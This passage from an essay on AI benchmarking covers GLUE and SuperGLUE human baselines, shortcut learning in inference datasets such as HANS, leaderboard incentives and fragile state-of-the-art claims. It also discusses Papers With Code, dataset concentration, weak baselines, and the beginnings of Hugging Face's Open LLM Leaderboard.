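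The human estimate was also low. Nangia and Bowman called it conservative, and linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 on CoLA, compared with 66.4 for the workers. On examples where all five workers agreed, people's lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. The workers did worst relative to the models on the Quora questions, but Nangia and Bowman could not write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels. BERT and BigBird had learned the labelling habits from 364,000 examples, much as ImageNet models learned which of several correct objects the annotators tended to name. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on at most 500 examples per task, its average score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

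### SuperGLUE

In 2019 several of the same researchers concluded that GLUE could no longer measure progress and built a harder replacement. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, describe how they asked the field for proposals, received about 30 and tried the suitable ones on both BERT and people. They dropped tasks that were already easy for the machine or too hard for people without long training. Eight tasks remained:

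- **BoolQ:** answer a yes-or-no question, typed by a Google user, about a short passage.
- **CB:** decide whether a text entails a claim that appears inside one of its sentences.
- **COPA:** choose the more plausible of two causes or effects.
- **MultiRC:** mark each of several possible answers about a paragraph as true or false.
- **ReCoRD:** fill in a missing name in a statement about a news article.
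- **RTE:** the same inference task as in GLUE.
- **WiC:** decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.
- **WSC:** decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun, the problem behind GLUE's WNLI.

Wang and colleagues found no fair way to weight the tasks, so they again weighted them equally. They expected significant progress to require substantive innovations in several areas of machine learning. A system passed the human average in less than two years. A later revision of *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) was the first to do so, scoring 89.9 against the human average of 89.8, and that a larger entry topped the leaderboard in early January 2021. The paper calls this a milestone toward general AI but adds that the model is nowhere near human-level understanding of language.

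A 0.1-point lead over the human score means little when that score is uncertain. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that SuperGLUE's creators took the human scores for four tasks from earlier papers and measured the others themselves, in some cases on only 100 test examples. A score near 90% on 100 examples has a standard error of about 3 points.

### Shortcuts in the data

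A model could also earn a high score without learning the task the benchmark was named after. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined two large inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. GLUE includes MultiNLI as its MNLI task, and GLUE's creators recommended SNLI as extra training data. To build each dataset, researchers showed online workers a premise and asked them to write three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false.

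Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on both sentences, so the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI and on 53.9% and 52.3% of MultiNLI's two test sets.

The workers' wording revealed the answers. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks while she talks to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis uses the vague phrase "at least three people", the neutral one adds that the woman is selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the false one contains "not". Across the data, negations were a sign of contradiction and long sentences of the neutral label. Even "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the original pictures showed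 dogs. The instructions may have made this worse, because their sample answer for an entailed hypothesis used "animals" and "outdoors", which both became signs of entailment.

The researchers then divided each test set into easy examples, which the classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading inference models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI's first test set it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The models must also have used the premise, or they would have done far worse on the hard examples, but their overall scores overstated how well they could reason from one sentence to another. Removing the easy examples from the training data would not solve the problem, because if every contradiction containing "no" were removed, "no" would become a sign of the other two labels.

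McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested a different shortcut. They suspected that models predict entailment whenever all the words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise. This rule works for the example of the judge and the actor above, but it fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In the MNLI training data, 2,158 examples support the rule and only 261 contradict it, so training does little to correct a model that relies on it.

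McCoy and colleagues generated a test called HANS, with 30,000 examples, from sentence templates they wrote. It covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. In the first narrower version, the model accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". In the other, it accepts any complete grammatical unit, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". The rules give the right answer for only half of the examples. The table gives the accuracy of four models trained on MNLI. The HANS results are for the half where the rules give the wrong answer, and random guessing would score 50% there.

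| Model | MNLI test | Word overlap | Run of words | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models scored between 93% and 100% on the half that fits the rules. Online workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, but their accuracy was nearly equal on both halves. Three linguists averaged 97%.

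McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the MNLI training data, about 8% of its size, and retrained BERT. It then got almost everything on HANS right, while its accuracy on the MNLI test rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. The MNLI scores therefore hardly differed between the model that confused who paid whom and the one that did not. The retrained BERT still failed on some kinds of sentence that the researchers had left out of the extra training data. On comparison sentences from another study, its accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short examples but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

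GLUE included a separate diagnostic set of inference examples, on which classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did no better than chance. In 2019, the leading systems reached a correlation of 0.42 with the right answers on this set, compared with 0.80 for people. The website showed these results next to the leaderboard but did not count them in the average.

Shortcuts of this kind also appear in datasets newer than GLUE. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also predict labels from the hypothesis alone when a language model has written the dataset. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a training method that gives less weight to examples with obvious clues. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 points. A team that reduces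 its model's reliance on shortcuts can therefore expect almost no improvement in its score on the standard test.

### Nine tasks and general ability

Solving every GLUE task, even without shortcuts, would show only that a model could do those tasks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) objects to treating such suites as measures of general ability. The GLUE paper presents the benchmark as a general-purpose evaluation because it covers a range of task types, kinds of text and amounts of training data. Raji and colleagues think this suggests that success on the chosen tasks is at least progress towards solving language understanding as a whole. NLP researchers then adopted the score as a general marker of progress, but a varied list of tasks still doesn't represent all of language understanding.

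SuperGLUE's selection criteria support the objection. Tasks had to have existing public training data, simple formats and answers that a program could grade, which ruled out some tasks that involve writing text. The criteria also excluded specialist material such as medical notes and favoured tasks that were difficult for BERT in 2019. These rules are sensible for a competition, but they do not produce a representative sample of what people do with language. The suite also covers only English.

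GLUE scores did reflect a real advance. Pretraining means learning from large amounts of unlabelled text before training on a task. The best baseline that used pretraining only for representations of single words scored 63.7, while the pretrained models ELMo, GPT and BERT scored 66.5, 72.8 and 80.2. Gaps that wide are hard to explain by the choice of nine tasks, and BERT's approach became the starting point for the systems that followed. The objection is strongest when someone treats a lead of a point or two as evidence of better language understanding in general.

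### What users want and what the ranking counts

Practitioners, the people who use models, care about more than accuracy. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, borrow the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good. They treat the leaderboard as a consumer and compare its utility function with that of practitioners. If the two matched, the ranking would be a good guide for practitioners, but the paper describes three differences.

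- **Small gains:** a leaderboard's utility depends only on rank, so it rises in steps, when a model overtakes another. A practitioner benefits from any gain in accuracy, even if the model's rank stays the same.
- **Cost:** a leaderboard treats predictions as free. Practitioners pay for them in computing power, energy and waiting time, and a top model that is too big for them to run has no value to them at all.
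- **Robustness:** practitioners benefit if a model copes with unfamiliar or deliberately misleading text and works equally well for all groups of people. None of this changes its rank unless the test data happen to measure it.

Suppose a simple word-counting model gets 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and a large BERT-based model 92%. Many users would like a small, fast model that gets about 85%, but the leaderboard gives researchers little reason to build one, since it would score seven points below the record. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found this pattern on the SNLI leaderboard, where most entries were large models with more than 85% accuracy.

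Researchers built smaller and faster models anyway. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster and keeps 97% of BERT's language understanding. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge this but argue that researchers would do more such work if efficiency also improved a model's rank. That is plausible, but they don't estimate how much more.

Users differ, and no ranking could satisfy them all, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mainly propose new reporting rules rather than a better single formula. Leaderboards would require every entry to report its size, training time, energy efficiency and latency (the time it takes to answer). Visitors could then set their own weights, hide models above a certain size and get a personal ranking. Leaderboards could also report a model's accuracy for the group it serves worst. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to enforce the reporting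 because developers have little reason to volunteer the figures, and conferences see many models only after they have appeared on a leaderboard.

A second proposal is to rank models for particular types of user, such as programmers of multiplayer games who need fast answers. To estimate what such a group wants, one could ask its members how much they would pay to cut latency from 200 to 100 milliseconds, or infer their preferences from the models they use. However, few developers publish usage figures, and people often choose models without full information.

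### The benchmark lottery

The choice of tasks can decide which model wins. Bowman and Dahl, in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), concentrate on the benchmark tasks themselves. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, ask instead how the selection of tasks affects which methods succeed. They argue that a method has to suit the tasks the field happens to have adopted, and has to arrive at the right moment, before it can count as the best. Made-up scores for three models on four tasks show the problem:

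| Model | Questions | Paraphrase | Inference | Pronouns | Average of all four | Without pronouns | Inference and pronouns only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 84 | 70 | 83.0 | **87.3** | 77.0 |
| B | 84 | 85 | 86 | 81 | **84.0** | 85.0 | 83.5 |
| C | 80 | 82 | 91 | 78 | 82.8 | 84.3 | **84.5** |

Each model ranks first under one selection of tasks, with the same scores throughout. B has the highest average across all tasks; it does well on every task but is best only on pronouns. Dehghani and colleagues point out that averaging rewards models like B, while someone who needs only one task may be better off with a model that specialises in it.

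They tested this by ranking 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from SuperGLUE's eight. Six different models came first in at least one ranking, and there were nearly 60 different versions of the top three, and nearly 60 of the top five. Most of the models were variations on one basic design, so many of the gaps between their scores may have been small. The experiment therefore probably overstates how easily the order of very different systems would change.

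Rankings changed much less in the ImageNet studies, where researchers changed the photographs or labels but kept the task of recognising objects. Changing the tasks also changes which abilities are measured. Hardt, too, considers rankings that combine many tasks less stable. Dehghani and colleagues recommend clearer guidelines, tests of statistical significance and "living" benchmarks that change over time.

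### Testing state-of-the-art claims

YongKyung Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, tried to measure how often the winner on an average score also wins in the ways that readers assume. Oh looked at ten public leaderboards for language, images, video, speech, tables and time series, none of them GLUE or SuperGLUE. For every pair among the top models, usually the top 20, Oh applied three tests to the model with the better average:

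1. **Size:** the mean difference between the two models, divided by the standard deviation of their differences across tasks, must be more than 0.2.
2. **Consistency:** the winner must do better on more than 60% of the tasks.
3. **Stability:** it must take the removal of more than 20% of the tasks to reverse the order.

In the made-up table, model B beats model A by one point on average. Its differences from A on the four tasks are −6, −3, +2 and +11, with a standard deviation of about 7.4. The first ratio is therefore 0.13, and B fails the size test. B also fails the consistency test because it wins only two of the four tasks. It passes the stability test, but only because one task is 25% of a four-task list.

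Oh calls a comparison fragile if the winner fails at least one test. About 52% of the 1,702 comparisons were fragile, with rates from 39% to 75% depending on the leaderboard. The rate was lowest on MMLU, whose questions span 57 subjects, and highest on a time series benchmark that squares the errors, so one unusual dataset can dominate the average. On MMLU, the rate was highest among the top ten models, which are the most likely to be called state of the art. Using fewer of MMLU's subjects made little difference.

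These figures depend on the thresholds and on counting a single failure as fragility. Oh writes that the rate stays above 50% on all ten leaderboards even with looser thresholds, but in the paper's own results the rate is below 50% on four of them at the standard thresholds. The tests also matter less to a user who needs the best average over exactly those tasks. Oh accepts that mean scores help people find good models, and objects only to calling the winner "state of the art" when the evidence shows just that it "ranks first on this benchmark". The phrase "state of the art" has often appeared in more than 30% of abstracts at major AI conferences in recent years.

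*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a ladder of claims about a system's results. The lowest claim is that the system obtained a certain score, and the next is that it beat specified rivals under matched conditions. The higher claims are that the new idea caused the gain, that the gain survives on different data, and that the method helps with the real task. A leaderboard normally supports only the lowest two, and HANS showed that a model can meet both and still fail on different data.

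Oh proposes that authors report win rates and effect sizes along with averages, and that conferences ask reviewers whether a paper's wording fits its evidence. Individual authors have little reason to make these changes, since bold claims help a paper and reviewers routinely ask for comparisons with the latest record. Medical journals faced a similar problem and adopted a checklist for reporting clinical trials.

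### What researchers say about the pressure

Church and Kordoni blamed poor reviewing for much of SOTA-chasing, but they wrote from experience. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) provides some wider evidence about attitudes. In May and June 2022, NLP researchers answered survey questions about disputed issues in the field and predicted how others would answer. They greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believe in the usefulness of benchmarks. Some of the pressure to chase scores may therefore come from a norm that fewer researchers hold than their colleagues assume, although the survey did not test this.

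Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, conducted in-depth interviews with eight computer science researchers about leaderboards for language models. All three who worked in NLP said reviewers expect a comparison with the best current models. One called it "a tradition that you have to compare your methods with highest SOTA". The two researchers in human-computer interaction and the two in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Reviewers in human-computer interaction accept studies that use older models, while those in systems and privacy look for theoretical guarantees. One researcher described reviewers asking why a study had not used larger models, which a university laboratory could not afford to run.

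Seven of the eight interviewees chose models mainly on their colleagues' recommendations. Seven also wanted leaderboards to show costs, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had asked for six years earlier. Sadeghi and colleagues emphasise what they call a paradox, that all eight distrusted the rankings but continued to use them as a rough guide. This is hard to reconcile with another finding, that five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview.

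Eight interviews can show that this pressure exists and how people describe it, but not how common it is. Even if only 37% of NLP researchers felt it, three picked at random would all report it about one time in twenty. If about half of the researchers in the two other fields felt it, four interviews would still miss it about one time in twenty. The researchers recruited participants through one Canadian university's computer science department and personal contacts, not at random. A master's student in NLP who used leaderboards himself conducted and analysed all the interviews. The participants were students and postdoctoral researchers, so the study doesn't show how professors, who supervise them and help to run the conferences, see this pressure.

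## Papers With Code: a catalogue of record scores

GLUE's website ranked systems on nine language tasks, and Papers With Code tried to do something similar for all of machine learning. It linked research papers to their code and the datasets they used, and it ranked their published scores in a separate table for each benchmark. A student could look up a task, see which paper held the record and download its code. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, the site became the field's default guide to leaderboards in 2018.

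Anyone could add a task or a score to Papers With Code, as long as the score had appeared in a preprint, conference paper or journal. Software then searched for other papers that used the same data. GLUE's server scored each team's answers, but Papers With Code mostly copied the numbers that authors reported. Any flaw in how a team obtained its score therefore carried over into the tables.

In a blog post, Robert Stojnic, one of the creators of Papers With Code, counted more than 18,000 papers, 1,500 leaderboards and 1,000 tasks on the site. That was probably an early count, since researchers who downloaded the site's data in 2021 found over 60,000 papers. By then the site belonged to Facebook, now Meta.

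Meta closed Papers With Code in July 2025. CodeSOTA, a rival service, says the site closed on 24 or 25 July and that the losses included the record tables and the interface for downloading them. The site's old data remain public. The old address then led to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, which added a page of trending papers with links to their code.

In June 2026 Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, announced a replacement for Papers with Code in *Reviving Papers with Code*, a post on the discussion site Hacker News. He uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards, and checks the results himself. When he posted, he had covered only prominent papers that he already knew held records. The new site's front page ranks papers by popularity, measured by how quickly their code is gaining stars, a kind of bookmark on the code-sharing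 site GitHub.

### Which datasets researchers use

Papers With Code recorded which papers used which datasets, so researchers could also use it to study the field itself. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) used a copy of the catalogue downloaded on 16 June 2021 to examine how much researchers on each task, such as face recognition, relied on a few datasets. It covered 133 of the larger tasks, with 26,691 papers between them, and examined how dataset use changed from 2015 to 2020.

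Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For n datasets, where dataset i has xᵢ uses and the average is x̄, the formula is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct a bias in small samples. Suppose a task has four datasets, with 70, 10, 10 and 10 uses. The differences between all pairs, counted in both directions, add up to 360, and 2n²x̄ is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800. Dividing 360 by 800 gives 0.45, or 0.60 after the correction. The median across the real tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. For comparison, South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's income figures, scored 0.63.

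Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration grew between 2015 and 2020, with the coefficient rising by 0.113 after controlling for each task's size, age and other characteristics that stayed constant. In the four-dataset example, a rise of that size would take the leading dataset from about 62% of all uses to 70%. Concentration grew more slowly in language tasks, and whether it grew at all depended on the statistical model.

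The coefficient can rise without researchers abandoning the smaller datasets. Adding three new datasets with one use each to the four in the example raises it from 0.60 to 0.76, although the leading dataset's share falls slightly. Some of the increase could therefore come from people publishing datasets that hardly anyone else uses. Koch and colleagues report that the trend largely held when they replaced the Gini coefficient with other measures, but their explanation would still have to account for the new datasets.

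Most communities do create their own data, and then often use somebody else's. The table gives the median across tasks.

| Area | Papers using datasets made for another task | Datasets made for the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Image generation is an extreme case, because only 7.49% of its papers tested on data built for that purpose. Borrowed data can work well, and some researchers add new labels before reusing it. But a dataset built for recognising objects may be a poor test of whether a program draws them convincingly.

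Face recognition shows what else can go wrong when many people depend on a few datasets. Eight datasets dominated papers in the field. Four of them, which accounted for about a third of all uses, had received funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government. The creators of two datasets later withdrew them, in one case after serious ethical violations. Several of the others contained marked racial and gender biases, and police forces use face recognition.

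Koch and colleagues also traced the datasets to the institutions that made them. Twelve institutions, including Stanford, Princeton, Microsoft, Google and Facebook, accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. The researchers suggest a "rich get richer" effect, in which using a famous dataset gives a paper credibility and makes the dataset more famous. They also suspect that these few institutions shape the field's agenda, but say they have no direct evidence of this.

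The concentration has less troubling explanations. Large datasets are expensive to make, and some need material that only a few organisations hold, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. A benchmark is also useful for comparison only if many people use it. Koch and colleagues accept these points but don't say how much concentration would be healthy.

The data Koch and colleagues took from Papers With Code also had limits. Volunteers defined the tasks, and the software counted a paper as using a dataset if it mentioned the dataset's name several times. Koch and colleagues removed some errors by discarding uses where the paper and dataset had no task in common. They credited each dataset to its last author's institution, so a dataset built by several institutions counted for only one of them. Papers missing from the catalogue tended to be rarely cited. If those papers used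 less common datasets, the real concentration was somewhat lower than the study found.

### Benchmarks that flatten and benchmarks nobody adopts

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used the same site to follow record scores on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only 1,935 of them (51%) had results from three or more dates, and the rest had too little data to show a trend.

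To see how records change, they selected benchmarks with at least five successive records over at least a year. This left 654 benchmarks with 1,079 curves, because some benchmarks use several metrics. A program then sorted the curves into three groups by shape:

- 460 curves rose fairly steadily.
- 378 rose early and then flattened.
- 241 stayed nearly flat for a while and then jumped.

About a third of the curves flattened early. Ott and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks quickly approach saturation, but a curve can also flatten because the problem has become too hard for current methods or because researchers have lost interest. It's impossible to tell these cases apart from the shape alone, and the study had no reliable estimate of the highest achievable score for most benchmarks, since few have human scores and wrong labels can put 100% out of reach.

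The researchers compared progress across tasks by dividing each gain by the total gain between the first and the latest record. If a benchmark's records go from 60% to 75%, 78% and 80%, the three gains count as 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. This puts different metrics on one scale but hides the absolute size of the gains. A benchmark whose records rose only from 60.0% to 60.4% could produce the same three numbers.

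Attention to datasets was as uneven as Koch and colleagues had found. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the remaining 78%. Ott and colleagues compared 20 of the popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets had come with their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. Datasets that could serve several tasks were also more popular, while launching a dataset as part of a competition made no clear difference.

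With only 40 datasets, the comparison can't show that a leaderboard makes a dataset popular. Well-funded teams are more likely to build leaderboards and more likely to attract attention for other reasons. Ott and colleagues still advise benchmark makers to set up a leaderboard, but they advise against combining all results into one number, because researchers would then optimise for that number.

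The catalogue's gaps matter more here than in the study of datasets. To estimate them, the researchers checked 365 of the papers that cited 20 datasets and found that 14 had set a new record. Scaled up to all 7,595 papers in the pool, this implies about 291 record-setting papers, of which the site had 95, or about a third. An estimate based on 14 papers is rough, and sampling error alone allows a true share between about a fifth and a half. Some benchmarks that look abandoned may have results that nobody entered, so 51% probably understates how many are in regular use.

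Even a complete catalogue would show only which benchmarks researchers use, and these may not be the ones others need. In a separate study, the same group compared the available medical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians wanted AI to do. No benchmark covered the most urgent requests, such as help with documentation and administration.

### Monoculture and the rhythm of records

Bernard Koch, who led the 2021 study, later wrote *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* with David Peterson. They argue that benchmarking helped turn AI research into an "epistemic monoculture", a field that pursues one kind of knowledge by one method. Boosting (which combines many weak models), Bayesian networks (which represent the probabilities linking causes and effects) and support vector machines all faded quickly around 2014, when deep learning took off. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to the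 practice of ranking models by accuracy, which favours deep learning because its accuracy usually improves with more data and computing power. Eriksson and colleagues quote their conclusion that under this system "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

They acknowledge the achievements of deep learning but object that the accuracy score leaves out concerns such as energy use, privacy, copyright and whether anyone can explain a model's decisions. The older methods may also have faded because they were worse at the tasks people cared about. A study of benchmark use can't separate the two explanations, since both are consistent with the older methods disappearing from the rankings.

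Campolo's *State-of-the-Art* (2025) examines how benchmarks affect researchers' sense of time. Eighteenth-century writers usually wrote "the present state of the art", and Campolo thinks "present" still describes the practice, though the word has since been dropped. A score has meaning only in relation to the current record, and when a benchmark saturates, a harder one replaces it. Researchers come to expect next year's progress to look like this year's, which Campolo calls a paradoxically conservative view of the future. The routine is also enjoyable, and he cites Liberman's remark that repeated training and testing is addictive, like a gambling game.

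Campolo presents these ideas as hypotheses, and the curves collected by Ott and colleagues support them only in part. Researchers may plan for small improvements, but record scores have been much harder to predict. Fewer than half of the curves rose steadily, and more than a fifth stayed flat before a sudden jump.

His essay also contains much of the case for benchmarks, which is that a shared score lets people with incompatible theories agree on which system did better and continue their work. Koch and colleagues add that poorer laboratories can use data that richer ones paid to collect.

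In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson says he thinks that without a striking result on ImageNet, a test that everyone understood, researchers might have taken many more years to accept neural networks, if they ever did. Max Welling agrees that solid benchmarks keep the field honest, but wants better metrics than the simplistic ones academics tend to use. Kyunghyun Cho sees nothing special in academic benchmarking and thinks researchers could evaluate their work much better if they stopped trying to publish as many papers as possible.

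Wilson's example weakens the monoculture argument, but AlexNet won by a wide margin. A new method that starts several points behind has no such win.

### Whether the gains were real

Defenders of benchmarks assume that a higher score at least means a better method. Several groups tested this assumption by rerunning old and new methods under equal conditions.

One such test was *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), by Musgrave and colleagues. In metric learning, a program learns to place similar items close together, so that a search can find photographs of the same product, for example. Papers had reported steady progress from new training methods. Liao and colleagues describe this study together with two others that controlled for everything except the training method. All the methods got the same kind of neural network, the same image processing, and an equal amount of computing for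 tuning their settings. The best methods then differed only marginally. Most of the apparent progress had come from newer papers using a stronger network, such as ResNet-50 instead of GoogLeNet, and from tuning the new method more than the old ones.

Unequal tuning can give a new method a large lead over an old one that is equally good. Suppose the accuracy of each method varies between settings with a standard deviation of two points. A team runs the old method once, with settings that are average for the dataset, and tries twenty settings for the new one. The best of twenty is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method wins by about 3.7 points. Unlike the lead of a lucky winner among twenty equal models, this lead could persist on fresh data, because good settings improve a system. But it is wrong to credit the new method for the gain, since the old one could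 have made the same gain with equal tuning.

Metric learning had a second problem with its evaluation measures. Normalised mutual information, a popular measure, gives higher scores on datasets with more categories, whatever the program does. None of the three usual measures gave higher scores to programs that placed different categories further apart, although that is a large part of what users want.

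*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) raised the same question about recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. A later, longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), examined neural recommenders from papers published at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. The researchers were able to reproduce twelve, and compared them all with the same set of simple methods.

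Eleven of the twelve performed worse than at least one of these simple methods. Some of the simple methods used nearest neighbours, recommending what people with similar histories liked. Others were linear models, which add up weighted evidence from a user's past choices. None of the twelve was consistently better than older learning methods such as matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and multiplies them to predict a match. The researchers concluded that the field had to some extent stagnated, despite many papers claiming records.

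The study covers a dozen systems from a few years, and only those that others could get to work, so it doesn't prove that neural networks are bad at recommendation. But if a simple method could have won all along, the long list of records left out the strongest method.

Weak baselines were also a recurring problem in the 107 papers that Liao and colleagues reviewed:

- **Search engines:** a method from 2004 that used no neural network beat all the neural ones published up to 2019.
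- **Graphs, such as social networks:** logistic regression, a basic statistical method, did about as well as neural networks with some careful preparation of the data, and ran orders of magnitude faster.
- **Patient records:** logistic regression also matched deep networks at clinical predictions.
- **Simulated robots:** a slightly modified random search, which tries random changes and keeps the useful ones, beat many deep learning methods.

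Details that papers don't mention can also decide the result. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, one group compared three implementations of the same method, TRPO, on a simulated running task. The best earned an average reward of nearly 2,000 and another only 500. Much of the apparent advantage of a later method, PPO, over TRPO came from small programming refinements that TRPO could use too. Adding these refinements made more difference than switching methods. PPO still did better when both methods had them or neither did, but by less than the original comparison had suggested.

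Scoring software can affect results more than differences between systems do. Machine translation researchers often use BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. Changing how the software splits text into words, together with a few other unreported settings, could move BLEU by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation dataset, the top two systems on Papers With Code were only 0.14 points apart. If their scores came from different settings, the table could not show which system translated better.

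Liao and colleagues reviewed papers that looked for faults, so their list can't show how often claimed progress is false. It includes a few cases where progress held up. Random search had seemed as good as more sophisticated ways of tuning a model's settings, but in competitions Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next, did better in many situations. The gains on ImageNet largely held up on new photographs, and the improved models also did better on other image collections. The worst failures came from areas where each team ran its own baselines and had little reason to run them well.

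The review ends in 2021, before chatbots became the main subject of leaderboards. Rerunning the competitors is much harder when companies keep their models and training data private. Working from published scores, Oh (2026) judged about half of the comparisons at the top of ten leaderboards fragile. Such scores can show that a lead is narrow or uneven, but not whether the losing model would have won with equal care in training.

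### Judging ideas instead of records

In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), a statistician at York University in Toronto, proposes changing what counts as a result. Diaz-Rodriguez thinks most work on neural networks now follows one of two patterns. Some researchers build large systems to beat a benchmark and can't say which part caused the gain. Others prove theorems about simplified models, from which we may learn little about real ones. Reviewers also tend to mistake size and complexity for depth, which puts small laboratories at a disadvantage.

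Under the proposal, researchers first state a claim about how or why a system behaves as it does, and say where it should apply and where it should fail. They then derive a "signature", a pattern that should appear in real models if the claim is right. Finally, they design an experiment to look for the pattern, with a control in which it should be absent. A leaderboard score can still help check whether a method works elsewhere, but the paper's success no longer depends on it.

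A technique called mixup trains a model on blends of two examples, such as an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog, with a label in the same proportions. The idea is that the model will then behave smoothly between examples. If so, its output should shift roughly in a straight line as one picture gradually turns into another, and it should memorise fewer wrong labels. Researchers can test both predictions without setting a record.

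Diaz-Rodriguez also describes a hypothetical study of whether language models stay closer to the topic of a prompt when it is longer. The researchers would give several models text segments of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from 200 private documents and measure how similar the replies were to the prompts. An older type of network would serve as the control. Reviewers would probably demand longer texts, newer models and a leaderboard score, but Diaz-Rodriguez argues that none of these would make the answer clearer. Diaz-Rodriguez advises reviewers to stop rejecting papers mainly because they set no record, and to ask for bigger experiments only when the claim is about bigger models.

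One objection is that researchers can design their own tests to confirm what they already believe, which is harder to do with a public benchmark. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that explicit predictions and controls can make a small experiment just as rigorous. That depends on how strictly researchers state the predictions. The proposal allows rough patterns, such as a trend that is "usually increasing", and some exceptions, so an author could call a mixed result a success. Registering the prediction before running the experiment would help, as it does in medicine, but the paper's guidance for authors doesn't require it.

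Others see machine learning as engineering, in which a method is good if it works. Diaz-Rodriguez answers that even engineers need to understand mechanisms if their progress is to last. The recommender papers support this reply, since years of reported gains had produced little progress. But the researchers who exposed the problem ran every method on the same data and compared scores, and Musgrave and colleagues did the same. These researchers needed fairer benchmarks, and a culture that cared less about scores might not have caught the errors sooner.

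Some researchers would use funding to address the inequality created by expensive experiments, without changing standards of evidence. Diaz-Rodriguez thinks the inequality and the standards are inseparable, because a standard that only a few laboratories can meet also excludes ideas that might have proved right. This argument is persuasive for claims that can be tested on small models, but weaker for claims about the largest models, which may behave differently.

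The hardest problem may be finding people to judge the ideas. A reviewer has to understand the subject well enough to tell a precise prediction from a vague one, and Church and Kordoni complained that authors can't count on getting such a reviewer. NLP researchers have said in interviews that reviewers expect comparisons with the best current models, so an author who follows Diaz-Rodriguez's advice risks rejection until reviewers follow it too.

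## The Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard and merged models

Hugging Face opened the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 to rank open large language models (LLMs), meaning those whose parameters anyone can download. Unlike Papers With Code, Hugging Face tested the models itself, giving each one the same questions in the same order and using the same software.

The leaderboard came from a Hugging Face team that had tried to reproduce published results and found it nearly impossible. Developers released scores without the code behind them and often used the prompts that gave their own model the best chance, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* (2024). The team tested a few models by hand and posted the results, and outside developers soon began submitting their own models. By June 2024, Hugging Face had evaluated about 7,400 models, and more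 than two million people had visited the site in ten months. In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* (2024), lead maintainer Clémentine Fourrier says that start-ups sometimes wrote to thank her team because a high rank had brought them a round of funding.

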